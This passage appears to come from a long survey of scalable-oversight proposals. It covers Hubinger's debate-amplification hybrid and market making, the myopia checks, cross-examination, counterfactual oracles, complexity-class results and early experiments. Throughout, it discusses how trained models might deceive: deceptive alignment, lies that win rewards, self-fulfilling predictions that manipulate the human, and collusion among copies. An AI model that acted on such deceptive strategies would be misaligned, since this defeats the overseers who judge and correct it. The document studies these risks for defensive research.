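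Annealing the reward away doesn't clearly solve this problem. HCH is the limit for an ideal learner with unlimited training, but a real model that had learned to deceive during the debates might keep deceiving after the reward was gone. Hubinger called the inner alignment of the hybrid "quite questionable" and thought it would depend on how good the transparency tools were.

Hubinger was also unsure whether the skills M learned from the reward would survive annealing. For them to last, success at the task has to correlate with good imitation of HCH. He thought debate was a good candidate because winning a debate means gaining human approval through language, and HCH also consists of people answering questions in language.

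### Do the debaters still play to win?

The argument for honesty in ordinary debate assumes that training brings both debaters to the equilibrium of a zero-sum game. A commenter on *Synthesizing amplification and debate* saw nothing in the hybrid that would ensure this. Hubinger replied that the hybrid used the same rewards and self-play as ordinary debate. The commenter then pointed out that people help write the arguments and don't behave as though they were in a zero-sum game.

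The commenter's example was a person who plays rock-paper-scissors on a model's advice but dislikes paper. When the model recommends paper, the person plays rock a third of the time. The best strategy is to play each move equally often, so the model has to recommend paper 50 percent of the time, scissors 33 percent and rock 17 percent. But this conflicts with imitation. If the person plays each move a third of the time, a model trained to imitate those moves recommends each one a third of the time, and the person then plays paper only 22 percent of the time.

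The error grows each time the model learns to match the person's moves. Paper loses another third of its share in each cycle and falls below 1 percent after nine cycles. An opponent could exploit this by playing paper, which beats the extra rocks. The debate reward would push the model to correct for the person's bias, while the imitation loss would push it to reproduce that bias. Keeping the imitation loss therefore makes the limit easier to understand, but the limit can still be wrong.

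Hubinger wasn't very worried about changing the debate equilibrium, since he mostly wanted the process to end in amplification. He also expected that M and the amplified model would usually become nearly identical by the end of training. If they did, the human would no longer distort the game, and a developer who annealed towards debate could recover the ordinary equilibrium. But while both losses are active, the usual argument for honesty in debate doesn't fully apply, and the model isn't simply approaching HCH.

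Another commenter doubted that the two sides would learn to oppose each other. If a correct answer would convince the judge, training might teach M to give that answer at every step, whichever side it was arguing. This may be harmless when the answer is correct, but it would be a problem if M learned to repeat a convincing wrong answer instead of attacking it. The commenter also noticed that a weak model might never satisfy the stopping rule. A fixed limit on the number of arguments, as in the 2018 game, would prevent endless debates.

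### Has anyone tested it?

No published experiment appears to train a model on both the imitation loss and the debate reward, but some test parts of the idea. Kenton and colleagues found that a competing critic made it harder for a model to exploit its judge, which gives some reason to prefer a debate reward to one without an opponent. But their solver and critic worked without human partners, and they didn't train the solver to imitate an amplified version of itself. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* also trained models to win debates without amplification.

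*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) comes closer in that it uses debates to help train another model. Strong models that the supervisor can't fully trust debate each other, and a weak model learns with their arguments as context. Groups of weak models made better use of long arguments and supervised more reliably. The combined method improved results on a set of standard language tasks. This is some evidence that a weaker system can learn from a debate between stronger ones, but the debaters weren't learning to imitate a human who had their help.

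Researchers could test this directly by training the same model with imitation alone, with the debate reward alone, and with a debate reward that they anneal away. They would need questions on which people make predictable mistakes, to see whether the third model still corrects those mistakes once the reward is gone or goes back to copying them. They would also have to check whether any habit of misleading the human outlasts the reward that produced it.

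## How does market making replace the second debater with a predictor?

In Hubinger's combination of debate and amplification, a person helps write every argument, but his other 2020 proposal, market making, needs a person only at the end. One model, M, predicts what the person will believe after reading all the arguments. A second model, Adv, writes the arguments and earns a reward whenever M changes its prediction. After training, developers deploy M and discard Adv.

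If no further argument can change M's prediction, the prediction should match what the person would believe after hearing every argument that could sway them.

### The procedure

The simplest version works on yes-or-no questions. *AI safety via market making* describes it as a loop:

1. M reads the question and any arguments so far. It predicts p_t, the probability that the human will give to "yes" at the end.
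2. Adv writes an argument that should move M's prediction as far as possible, in either direction. It can question M while doing this.
3. The procedure adds the argument to the record, and M makes a new prediction, p_(t+1).
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until M's predictions stop changing or the run reaches a set limit.
5. The human reads the whole record and states a final belief, p*.

Training then reduces two losses, which the procedure calculates for every step:

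M's loss = −p* log p_t − (1 − p*) log(1 − p_t)

Adv's loss = −|p_t − p_(t+1)|

M's loss is the cross-entropy between its prediction and the human's final belief. For a given final belief, this loss is smallest when the two are equal. Adv's loss is negative and is lowest when M's prediction changes most. M makes no prediction after the last argument, so the developer either uses the human's final belief in its place or runs M once more.

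Suppose the question is whether Hugh should book a trip to Bali. M starts at 0.6. Adv points out that the hotel has halved its price, and M moves to 0.9. Adv then points out that Hugh's passport won't arrive in time, and M drops to 0.3. Nothing else Adv can say changes the prediction, and the human's final belief is also 0.3.

| Latest argument | M's prediction | M's loss | Adv's reward for its next argument |
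|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.3 |
| The hotel is half price | 0.9 | 1.64 | 0.6 |
| The passport will be late | 0.3 | 0.61 | 0 |

M's last prediction is exactly right, but its loss is still 0.61 because the human remains unsure.

This game is not zero-sum, because the two models' losses add up to a different total at each step (0.49, 1.04 and 0.61). The argument about the passport benefits both models, since Adv earns 0.6 for it and M's next loss is much smaller. The usual case for honesty in debate relies on opposed rewards, so it doesn't directly apply here. Adv has a reason to overturn its own last argument. It argues for the trip when M's prediction has more room to rise and against it when the prediction has more room to fall, so one model argues both sides, as two debaters would.

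After enough similar runs, M should learn to account for problems like the late passport and predict 0.3 from the start. Mentioning the cheap hotel then no longer changes M's prediction, so Adv gets no reward for it. Hubinger described the ideal result as an oracle for what the human would think after seeing all the relevant information. A user would ask M a question and read its first prediction, without anyone writing the arguments. He didn't expect Adv to be very useful by then, because M would keep learning to anticipate whatever Adv had learned to say.

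### A market in what someone will believe

The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if some event happens. If a "yes" share costs 40 cents, the price implies a 40 percent chance of the event. A "no" share, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen, then costs 60 cents.

Hubinger imagined a trader whose purchases are too small to affect the price, but who can change how likely the event is. Suppose this trader has $100 and can raise the probability from 0.4 to 0.7. The trader can buy 250 "yes" shares at 40 cents each, which will be worth $175 on average, a return of 75 percent. If the trader can instead lower the probability to 0.1, they can buy about 167 "no" shares at 60 cents each. These will be worth $150 on average, a return of 50 percent.

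In general, if the price is p and the trader changes the probability to q, the expected return is (q − p)/p when q is higher and (p − q)/(1 − p) when q is lower. It is zero when q equals p and grows steadily as q moves away in either direction. Adv's reward is a simpler version of this, the distance between two predictions, so Adv receives 0.3 for each change in the example.

If such a market has a stable price, traders who could move the probability far from that price would already have bought shares to do so. The price therefore approximates how likely the event would be after every possible manipulation, including those nobody has carried out yet. In market making, the event is the human's final answer, and the manipulations are arguments. M acts as the market maker, which quotes prices, and Adv acts as the trader.

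The comparison isn't exact, because a training run includes only a limited number of arguments. Hubinger replied that if the predictions have settled, no single further argument should change them much, because Adv would already have used any argument that could. A stable price also doesn't show whether the arguments are sound, since a trader can profit as easily from a misleading argument as from a good one.

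### Paying an adviser to change your mind

While working on the proposal, Hubinger found that it resembled an older one by Katja Grace. In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, she considers a client who needs the answer to a yes-or-no question and knows an adviser with plenty of evidence. The adviser can't fake evidence but can choose what to show, and could probably make a case for either answer. Grace proposes paying the adviser every time the client changes their mind within a fixed period.

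Suppose the client thinks the answer is no, but all the evidence would persuade them that it is yes. The adviser can earn another payment by showing the rest of the evidence. The adviser's most profitable plan must therefore end with the client believing whatever the full evidence supports, although the adviser may not reveal all of it. Grace thought this would work even for questions about what someone ought to do, without the adviser having to share the client's values.

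The client could cheat by changing their mind and not admitting it. Grace proposes that the client commit in advance to acting on their stated belief when the period ends, or to betting on it. A client who lies about their belief to avoid a payment would then risk having to act on an answer they no longer accept.

Paul Christiano considered the scheme and eventually rejected it. According to Hubinger, Christiano objected that an adviser who plans ahead would divide the evidence into ever smaller pieces to collect more payments. The client would get to the truth in the end but might have to pay a huge amount and wait a very long time.

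Dividing the evidence into steps doesn't always increase Adv's total under Hubinger's reward. Adv gets 0.6 for moving a prediction from 0.2 to 0.8, whether in one step or through 0.4 and 0.6. But Adv can get more by alternating between evidence for each side. If the predictions run 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8, the sizes of the changes add up to 1.4, although the start and end are the same.

Hubinger's solution is to make Adv myopic, so that it considers only the reward for its next argument. In the alternating example, Adv has three pieces of evidence for "yes" and two for "no". A myopic Adv would present all three favourable pieces at once, because that changes M's prediction the most immediately. If M treats the five pieces as independent evidence, its prediction rises to about 0.95. Adv then presents both unfavourable pieces, and the prediction falls to 0.8. Adv earns only 0.91 in total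 and presents all the evidence in two arguments instead of five.

A myopic adviser still has a reason to leave out information. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which someone thinks an event has a 10 percent chance of happening. A striking claim raises this to 40 percent, but the claim with some context raises it only to 20 percent. An adviser paid for the immediate change in belief will mention the claim and omit the context.

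Under Hubinger's reward, the claim alone earns 0.3 and the claim with its context earns 0.1, so a myopic Adv would leave out the context too. But once M has moved to 0.4, adding the context earns 0.2, and Adv should supply it in the next step. Using a myopic Adv therefore relies on the procedure running long enough for omissions to be corrected. If it stops after one argument, the human is left with an estimate of 40 percent.

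A myopic Adv also has trouble with arguments that take several steps. The first half of a proof may not change anyone's mind, so Adv gets no reward for it and has no reason to present it. A debater who expects a verdict at the end would be willing to present it. Adv could put the whole proof into one argument, but only if it fits the length limit and the human can still follow it.

### Per-step and per-episode myopia

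Hubinger also wanted myopia because he worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that people will deploy it, then pursues some other goal. A model can follow such a plan only if it cares about what happens after the current task.

Each debate is one training episode. A debater with per-episode myopia is optimizing only to win the current debate, but it can plan within that debate, for example by asking a harmless question now to set up a contradiction three turns later. Market making allows a stricter condition, per-step myopia, under which a model doesn't plan beyond its next output.

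Hubinger expected per-step myopia, the stricter condition, to be easier to check than per-episode myopia. Good debaters plan ahead, so if transparency tools show a debater planning four moves ahead, the inspector still has to work out whether the plan extends past the end of the debate. If the tools show Adv planning four arguments ahead, the inspector already knows that something is wrong, because a model with per-step myopia would not plan over several steps. Hubinger thought this was the most important difference between debate and market making for inner alignment.

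The check may be harder than this suggests. A single argument can be hundreds of words long, and a language model needs to plan to write it well. An inspector would have to distinguish planning within an argument from planning beyond it, which is similar to the problem Hubinger hoped to avoid.

Myopia in Hubinger's sense also requires Adv to treat M as fixed. Once M can predict the final belief from the start, Adv gets no reward for presenting everything it knows. One commenter suggested that Adv could keep getting rewards by staying silent at random times, so that M could never be sure which arguments the human would hear, and thought this could work even at a single step. Hubinger replied that a myopic Adv should choose the best argument against the current M, without considering how its own habits have influenced M's training. He said that some standard training methods don't discourage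 this myopic behaviour but don't guarantee it either. He proposed enforcing it with extra oversight, but admitted that nobody knew whether this would work.

He didn't think the need for myopia was a weakness specific to market making. In amplification, a model that planned ahead might give advice that makes the human easier to match. Reinforcement learning also seems to need at least per-episode myopia to avoid deceptive alignment.

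### Questions with many answers

A model that can only answer yes or no has limited uses, especially if it doesn't explain its answers and is sometimes wrong. Hubinger extended the method by having M predict the text of the human's final answer. Language models are well suited to this because they already assign a probability to every possible text, one word at a time.

Suppose the question is where Hugh should go on holiday, and M gives Bali a probability of 0.5, Alaska 0.3 and Hawaii 0.2. Adv points out that Hugh doesn't need a passport for Hawaii, and the probabilities change to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. M does well if it gave a high probability to the answer the human finally writes. Its loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so if the answer is Hawaii, the loss is 1.61 before the argument and 0.51 after it. Adv does well if M's old probabilities predict its new ones poorly.

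A developer would have to define carefully what counts as a change, because a loss that compares exact texts could reward Adv for changing the human's wording without changing their mind. For example, "Hawaii" and "Go to Hawaii" are different texts with the same meaning.

Hubinger's main argument for preferring the result of market making to that of debate is that Adv can bring up any position that would shift M's prediction, whereas a debate shows the human only the two most convincing positions. He otherwise expected very similar outcomes on questions like this one. If Bali and Alaska are the two strongest candidates but some people would choose Hawaii after hearing the case for it, Adv has a reason to make that case. The final belief should then be closer to the human's reflective equilibrium, the view they would settle on after considering every argument.

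He said he didn't hold this opinion very strongly, and there are reasons to doubt how large the advantage is. In the 2018 game, Bob is already free to defend Hawaii. Market making also gives the human more to read, because the record has to contain the arguments for every position that matters. If the run reaches its limit before Adv gets to Hawaii, the human never hears about it.

### Checking both models for deception

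Under the distance reward, Adv benefits from a successful lie. If M's prediction is 0.6 and Adv invents a discount that moves it to 0.9, Adv receives a reward of 0.3. To address this, Hubinger proposes borrowing cross-examination from debate. Each argument is stored with a copy of the Adv that wrote it, and later versions of Adv can question or inspect that copy.

At the next step, Adv can look for contradictions in the stored copy's answers and show them to the human. If the human then disregards the discount, M's prediction returns to 0.6, and Adv earns another 0.3 for exposing its own lie. Over many runs, M should learn that the human always finds out about such lies and that they don't affect the final belief. Its prediction will then stay at 0.6 when Adv invents the discount, so the lie will earn Adv nothing. Hubinger noted that this discourages only the lies that Adv can catch.

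The method also depends on myopia here. Adv earns a total of 0.6 from the lie and its exposure, and the prediction ends where it started. Until M learns to ignore the lies, an Adv that planned ahead could invent lies in order to expose them. In a debate, the opponent gets the reward for exposing a lie, so the liar can't gain this way.

Cross-examining Adv does nothing to keep M honest, which is a serious problem because people will use M after training. Hubinger suggested adding a penalty to M's loss, based on a human's assessment of whether M is behaving myopically. The human would assess this during training, using transparency tools and M's help. M should get better at helping as it gets better at predicting what the human would conclude after careful thought, but only if its training includes many questions about oversight. Adv would receive the same kind of penalty, also assessed with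 M's help.

Relying on M to help inspect itself is risky, since a model that had already become deceptive could give misleading help. Hubinger's plan was to find and penalise planning ahead as soon as it appeared, before M could deceive anyone. He saw M's ability to act as an overseer separate from the model making the arguments as an advantage, although he accepted that developers could add an overseer to ordinary debate too. A disadvantage of market making is that developers have to keep two different models aligned, whereas debate and amplification each need only one.

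### Predictions that make themselves true

M can have an incentive to influence people even though its only job is to predict, because a prediction can change the outcome. If M predicts that Hugh will decide against Bali, and Hugh trusts M, the prediction may persuade him. The human can see M's predictions even during training, because Hubinger allowed Adv to quote them in its arguments.

M's loss can reward this kind of influence. Suppose the human would believe 0.3 if left alone, but moves halfway towards whatever M predicts. If M predicts 0.3, the final belief is 0.3 and M's loss is 0.61. If M predicts 0.1, the final belief falls to 0.2 and M's loss is only about 0.54. The second prediction is less accurate and moves the human away from their own view, yet it gives M a lower loss.

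This happens because cross-entropy is lower when the human ends up more certain. M's loss for an exact prediction is 0.61 when the final belief is 0.3 but less than 0.06 when it is 0.01. If the human trusted M completely, every prediction would come true, and M would minimize its loss by predicting that the human will be almost certain one way or the other.

Hubinger recognised in a footnote that, for this reason, prediction isn't automatically myopic. He wanted M to behave like a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody acted on its prediction. In the example, such an oracle would predict 0.3. He contrasted it with the Predict-O-Matic, an imagined forecasting machine that accounts for the effects of its own forecasts. Both might be equally accurate in training if the human rarely saw their predictions, so accuracy alone wouldn't show which kind of model M had become.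 He therefore wanted to check M, as well as Adv, for myopia.

### Later versions

Adv's reward depends on how far a prediction moves, even if the move later proves mistaken. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh changed this when they extended market making to decisions in general. In their version, several copies of one model speak in turn, and the procedure records what the human would decide after each statement. Once the human has heard everything, each copy receives a reward for how much its statement improved the decision, minus a penalty for making the statement.

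Suppose Hugh plans to go to Alaska. One copy tells him that Bali is warmer, and he switches to Bali. Another tells him that his passport won't arrive in time, and he switches back. After hearing both, Hugh values the trip to Alaska at 6 and the trip to Bali, which he can't take, at 0. If nothing is deducted for the statements, the copy that sent him to Bali receives −6 and the copy that corrected the mistake receives 6. Market making would have rewarded Adv for both changes.

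This game isn't zero-sum either. Ignoring costs, the rewards add up to how much better Hugh thinks his last decision is than his first, so the copies can all gain by making him overrate the last one. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh warned that any fixed number of copies might collude in this way, so they let new copies keep joining until one expects to gain nothing by speaking, hoping that a newcomer would expose any collusion.

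In the equilibrium they describe, the first copy makes a statement that no later copy can gain by challenging, and the others stay silent. Ideal market making ends similarly, with M giving the final answer before Adv has argued. However, the copies may not make the best statement if refuting it takes little effort and defending it against the refutation takes a lot.

*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) adapts market making to groups of language models that act as traders and update a shared probability as they add evidence. Its agents are also myopic, but in the sense that they can't see earlier information, whereas Hubinger's Adv reads all the earlier arguments and ignores only future rewards. Hiding earlier information might make a long-term plan harder to carry out, but it doesn't show that an agent has stopped planning.

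Hubinger hoped that training would make M better than an ordinary language model at predicting what people think after seeing the relevant arguments, and he called for experiments to test this. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes's project for a 2024 course on AI alignment, is a small working version built with openly available language models. The models could fill the roles in the loop, but Holmes hadn't yet implemented the training steps, so the project couldn't test whether M's predictions improve or whether Adv stays myopic.

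## Does market making lead to correct answers?

Market making stops when no further argument would change M's prediction of what the human will believe. But that final belief can still be false, because people who have heard every argument may find the case for the wrong answer more persuasive.

In the discussion of *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger said he wasn't sure that the answers would be good even if training worked perfectly, so that M gave exactly the answer the human would settle on. Some false arguments might convince people more than any true argument could, whatever counterarguments they heard. He noted that debate has the same weakness.

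### Why a belief might stop changing

Predictions can also settle because the human has stopped considering new arguments. One commenter imagined an opening argument so manipulative that the human adopts an extreme view and ignores everything after it. M's predictions would then stop changing, and Adv would receive the largest reward available for that step. The commenter added that debaters could manipulate a judge in the same way.

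Some questions take too long to settle. Another commenter's example was asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about it for centuries and still don't fully understand parts of it, such as when voting is rational. If a run ends after a fixed number of arguments, M learns to predict whatever the human believes at that point, which might depend mostly on their background and psychology.

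Hubinger intended each run to continue until the predictions settle. In practice, developers could only train M on questions that settle reasonably quickly, and he said nobody knew enough about neural networks to predict what M would do with a question that took much longer. He guessed that M would become deceptive if developers simply scaled up current methods. If it didn't, he expected it to pursue some proxy goal instead of reporting the human's settled view. He presented market making as a good objective to train towards and didn't claim to have solved this problem.

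### Comparing arguments or reaching a conclusion

Rohin Shah liked the simplicity of looking for the point where the human stops changing their mind, but he thought market making could answer fewer questions than debate. In market making, the human has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments in the record, while a debate judge only has to recognise which of two arguments is better.

His example was adding up a list of numbers when the human can add only two at a time. The list 3, 8, 2, 7, 5, 1, 9, 4 adds up to 39. Suppose Alice claims in a debate that the total is 41. She says the first four numbers add up to 20, which is true, so she has to claim 21 for the last four, which add up to 19. Bob challenges that half. Alice then claims 6 for 5 and 1, and 15 for 9 and 4. Bob challenges the second pair, the judge adds 9 and 4 to get 13, and Alice loses. The judge needs only three additions: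 20 + 21, 6 + 15 and 9 + 4.

In market making, Adv could also claim that the first four numbers add up to 20. But Shah argued that the human can't check this and has no reason to trust Adv, so the claim is worthless. Adv has to show all seven additions, from 3 + 8 = 11 and 11 + 2 = 13 up to 35 + 4 = 39. The difference grows quickly with the length of the list.

| Numbers in the list | Additions in a debate | Additions in market making |
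|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 7 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,023 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 1,048,575 |

Shah compared the complexity of market making to NP, where someone supplies a solution short enough for the judge to check in full, and that of debate to PSPACE. Market making would therefore handle fewer questions than debate with records of equal length. A developer could compensate by allowing much longer records, but this would make training more expensive.

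### Letting Adv quote M

Hubinger called this a very good point, but he thought market making could get round it if Adv may quote M's predictions on other questions. The human can then ignore everything except two kinds of argument:

1. The total of this list is a because a is the only number in it.
2. The total of this list is z because M's most likely answer for the first half is x, its most likely answer for the second half is y, and x + y = z.

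His proof is about an unexploitable market, in which Adv has no argument left that would change M's prediction. It begins with lists of one number. If M gives the wrong total for the list containing only 9, Adv can use the first kind of argument to correct it and collect a reward. So M's prediction is stable only if it is 9.

Now suppose that M is right about every list shorter than the one in question. Adv can use only the second kind of argument, and M's totals for the two halves are correct because the halves are shorter lists. The human checks the addition, so Adv can argue only for the true total. This means Adv can change M's prediction exactly when that prediction is wrong. M must therefore be right about lists of two numbers, then four, then eight, and so on.

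For the list of eight, Adv quotes M's totals of 20 and 19, and the human adds them to get 39. One argument is enough for a list of any length, whereas in debate the number of arguments grows slowly with the length of the list.

Most of the work now happens in training instead of in the record. To give the correct total for the list of eight, M must already give correct totals for 14 shorter lists: two lists of four numbers, four of two, and eight of one. The human has checked only the final addition, not any of the totals M quoted.

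Shah objected that M will often be wrong during training. Suppose M wrongly outputs 21 as the sum of the last four numbers. Adv quotes this, the human adds 20 and 21, and training moves M towards a total of 41. Adv has an incentive to look for such errors, because quoting one can change M's prediction as much as quoting a correct total.

Another commenter pointed out that longer chains make this worse. If M has an independent 99 percent chance of being right about each shorter list, it has about an 87 percent chance of being right about all 14. For a list of 1,024 numbers, there are 2,046 shorter lists, and the chance that M is right about all of them is about one in a billion. The correct total might then not give M the lowest loss.

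One commenter replied that M should learn the easy cases first. A human who knows this could give more weight to arguments that rely on simpler questions. If Adv quotes a mistaken prediction to argue for a wrong total, the next version of Adv can point out that M gives 143 as the total of all but the last number, that the last number is 12, and that the full total must therefore be 155. Correct answers would then gradually spread from short lists to long ones. The commenter accepted that this reply is much less natural for questions with no obvious simpler version. Hubinger also suggested sometimes running market making on the smaller questions themselves, which would train M on the predictions that later arguments rely on.

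### Arguments that support each other

Shah's second example shows what can happen when arguments don't lead to simpler questions. Suppose M believes that 8 − 5 = 2 and that 2 + 5 = 8. Both are false, but each follows from the other. If the human asks about 8 − 5, Adv can answer 2 and quote M's prediction that 2 + 5 = 8. Adv can defend the second equation with the first in the same way. The mistake is obvious with numbers this small, so Shah asked readers to imagine equations so long that the human can check only that one follows from the other.

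If the human will accept only these arguments, neither prediction ever changes. The market is unexploitable even though M is wrong about both questions.

Hubinger's rule for adding up lists excludes such circles because each argument refers to shorter lists and every chain ends at a single number. Computer scientists call this structure a directed acyclic graph, meaning that following the links between claims never leads back to the starting point. Most practical questions have no such order. For example, Hugh might trust a hotel because its reviews are good and trust the reviews because the hotel seems honest, and neither claim is simpler than the other.

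Hubinger believed that, in theory, the human could insist on arguments that get simpler for any question that a computer can answer. Shah replied that people wouldn't manage this in practice, and compared it to saying that a person could in theory write a reward that captures everything they want. But he also thought circles might not matter, and wanted to see experiments. There are usually many ways to argue for a true claim, so the false answer would survive only if M were wrong about all of them in a matching way.

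Amplification has the same weakness. Suppose one person has to work out 100 + 100 and asks a second person for 2 × 100. The second person asks a third for 100 + 100, and the third, who can't ask anyone else, guesses 150. The error then passes back to the first person. Making the chain longer doesn't help if everyone keeps rewording the question in the same two ways.

Debate is partly protected against circular arguments because the judge sees the whole line of argument. If a debater defends a claim by returning to it three statements later, the opponent can point this out. This doesn't work if the circle is longer than the debate. Shah hoped that such a debate would end in a draw, or that a debater could win by saying early on that there wasn't enough time to decide the question. The commenter who had raised the problem didn't see why this was a reason for optimism.

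### Paying to pursue a claim

Beth Barnes suggested that debaters give up some of their score each time they want to examine a statement more deeply. The judge would trust a claim only if both debaters accept it or someone follows it down to a point the judge can check.

Suppose, for illustration, that the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a debater loses 0.1 for each step deeper they take the debate. An honest debater whose claim is under attack can go three steps deeper, reach something the judge can check, and finish with 0.7. A debater with a circular argument can also go three steps deeper but never reaches anything the judge can check, so they lose when the debate hits its depth limit and finish with −1.3.

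One commenter thought the rule would punish the wrong side, because the honest debater would have to pay to expose the circular argument. Barnes replied that the honest debater can instead state a different answer and leave the opponent to pay. If the opponent won't pay either, the judge sees two unsupported answers and believes neither. An answer that rests on an endless chain of claims would likewise lose to one with a finite argument and draw with one that has no argument.

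The commenter found this promising but wasn't sure it would work, and pointed to a written judging procedure for debate that looked very different. Barnes said she had meant to describe the same procedure. Even if the scheme works, it protects the judge only by ignoring claims, so a true answer whose supporting argument exceeds the depth limit gets no more credit than a circular one. It also doesn't transfer directly to market making, where no rival can offer another answer and wait for Adv to be penalized.

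### Counting coins

In his coin example, Shah showed that M might fail to settle on the truth even when every argument is true. Someone flips a large number of coins, and the question is how many came up heads. M and Adv can see all the coins, but the human can look at only one at a time. The human assumes that Adv chooses which coins to reveal at random and that half of the remaining coins are heads:

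Estimate = heads seen + (coins not seen ÷ 2)

Suppose 520 of 1,000 coins are heads, and the record has room for ten coins. The human's estimate of the number of heads starts at 500. If the first coin is heads, the estimate becomes 1 + 999/2, or 500.5, and if it is tails, 499.5. Each later coin also changes the estimate by 0.5.

M has the true count of 520 heads, but training rewards it for predicting what the human will believe after seeing ten coins. If Adv reveals coins at random, the human will see about 5.2 heads and estimate a total of about 500.2, so M should start at 500.2. Each new coin then moves M's prediction by about 0.5, because M couldn't predict which coin Adv would reveal. Adv's total reward is about 5, whereas it would have been zero if M had predicted 520 from the start and kept that prediction.

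Adv could also choose the coins selectively. If it revealed ten heads every time, the human would end up at 505. M would learn to predict 505 from the start, and Adv would stop earning rewards. Adv could then gain by switching to tails, which would bring the human down to 495. Shah worried that this could go on indefinitely, with Adv changing its arguments whenever M learned to predict them. If some argument can always move the human away from any answer, including the true one, no prediction is stable.

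Shah gave a similar example with a list of 100 numbers. Adv tells the human that it picked two numbers at random, 20 and 30, so the total should be about 2,500. In fact, it picked two of the largest numbers, and the total is about 1,000. Hubinger replied that Adv wouldn't keep using this argument if another one could undo its effect, such as telling the human to use the halving rule. Shah pointed out that the second argument also has to fit in the record. Hubinger again suggested letting Adv quote M, this time on whether the human should believe the first argument. Shah agreed that if the human can trust M and training doesn't break down, M could in principle answer any question a computer can, but he doubted whether training would get that far.

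If the record has room for every coin, the human can count them all. Shah still wasn't sure that M would settle on the truth, because Adv might stay silent at random times. Hubinger considered such silence a failure of myopia. The question is difficult partly because Adv isn't playing a standard game. Training rewards it one step at a time, but each argument changes the situation it faces next. Shah thought one could prove that self-play in debate reaches a Nash equilibrium, because debate is a zero-sum game. He said he might write a small program to run the coin example with Hubinger's training method.

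The halving rule would solve the coin problem too. The human could ask M how many heads are in each half and add the two numbers. But Shah didn't think we could expect people to find such a rule for every question.

### How much could market making solve in theory?

In July 2020, Hubinger extended his argument about lists into a comparison of several safety proposals. Like Irving and colleagues, he treated the human as a polynomial-time algorithm. He also assumed that the models were arbitrarily powerful and trained to be optimal, and that the human could consult them. A proposal reaches a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the human has some strategy that would make an optimal model always answer correctly. His results, including an update six days later in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, are as follows.

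| Class | Problems in it | Proposals that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm can solve them in polynomial time | Imitating a human |
| PSPACE | An algorithm can solve them with a polynomial amount of memory | Debate |
| EXP | An algorithm can solve them in exponential time | Market making, amplification |
| NEXP | An algorithm can verify their solutions in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
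| R | Some algorithm can solve them, given unlimited time and memory | Market making and amplification, both with pointers |

Each class in the table contains the ones above it. The results are lower bounds, so a proposal might be more powerful than shown. Hubinger first put amplification at PSPACE, which made market making look stronger, but the update showed that his proof for market making also worked for amplification.

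The proof for R works like the one for adding up lists. Suppose a program answers the question but takes far too long for the human to follow, although the human can check a single step. Adv may argue that the next step leads to a certain state and that M predicts "yes" from there. If the next step ends the program, the human accepts only the result of that step. Each argument refers to a state one step closer to the end, and the program always stops, so the arguments can't be circular. M must be right when one step remains, then when two remain, and so on back to the beginning.

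The program's memory may be too large to read, so the human uses pointers, which are references to stored text that the human can look up piece by piece. Without pointers, the human asks what one part of the memory contains at one moment. Market making without pointers still reaches EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, because a short label can identify each step of an exponentially long program run. For example, numbering 2^100 steps takes only about 100 binary digits.

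These results are of little use for predicting what a trained model would do. They require M to be right about every intermediate state, and there may be more of these states than any computer could ever visit. One commenter argued that no physical machine could play perfectly, so a safety argument that depends on perfect play doesn't apply to machines people can build. Hubinger broadly agreed and said developers would need guarantees that also hold for imperfect models.

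The human in the proofs is just as unrealistic. Shah pointed out that he couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though multiplication is in P, but he could solve small examples of problems thought to lie outside P. The human must also know which arguments to accept. If a known program can answer the question, the human can check each step against it, but there is no such program for a question like where Hugh should go on holiday.

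Hubinger thought it reasonable to treat the proofs as analogies that give some idea of how powerful each proposal is. Shah still considered them a worthwhile check, much as it is reassuring to know a learning algorithm would work under ideal conditions. But he found them less convincing than the original proof for debate. That proof relies on two players narrowing a disagreement, which is also how he expected debate to encourage honesty in practice. He didn't expect any of these methods to work by simulating a program one step at a time.

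The comparison with NP also depends on which ideal assumptions one allows. Hubinger noted that debate reaches only NP if one doesn't assume optimal play and counts only problems whose answers the judge can verify. Shah is right that the two methods require different things of the human, but debate also needs near-perfect debaters to benefit from that difference.

### What have experiments tested?

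No published experiment appears to have trained M to predict the final belief of a human or weaker judge and then checked whether M's settled answers are correct. Holmes's 2024 demonstration didn't implement the training steps. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) built software for comparing oversight methods. They listed market making among the proposals but didn't run it.

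The experiments compared debate, consultancy, a judge working alone, and a simplified version of RLHF in which the judge reads one argument for one answer. GPT-4o-mini judged 100 school mathematics problems, and stronger models, some with calculators, argued for the answers. The score was how much better an AI system does by arguing for the true answer than for the false one, rather than the judge's accuracy. Out of a maximum of 2, debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42 depending on its format, the judge alone 1.24, simplified RLHF 1.23, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37.

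Sudhir and colleagues chose this measure because accuracy can make a useless method look good. A judge who believed whatever the model said would have high accuracy today, since current models usually choose the right answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 90 percent of the time in their sample. But such a judge would give the model no reason to be truthful.

*From Competition to Coordination* reports the closest thing to a test of market making, but its experiment is limited because one model played both M and the trader, the equivalent of Adv. M gave an answer, its reasons and a probability. The trader then wrote an argument intended to change that probability as much as possible, and M answered again. A run ended after ten answers, or sooner if M's last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The researchers compared the accuracy of M's last answer with that of its first.

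They used 16 models and five sets of questions with two possible answers. The questions covered common misconceptions, everyday dilemmas, general knowledge, and two kinds of moral judgment, labelled common-sense morality and justice. The table gives the average change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Models | Misconceptions | Dilemmas | General knowledge | Common-sense morality | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
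| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
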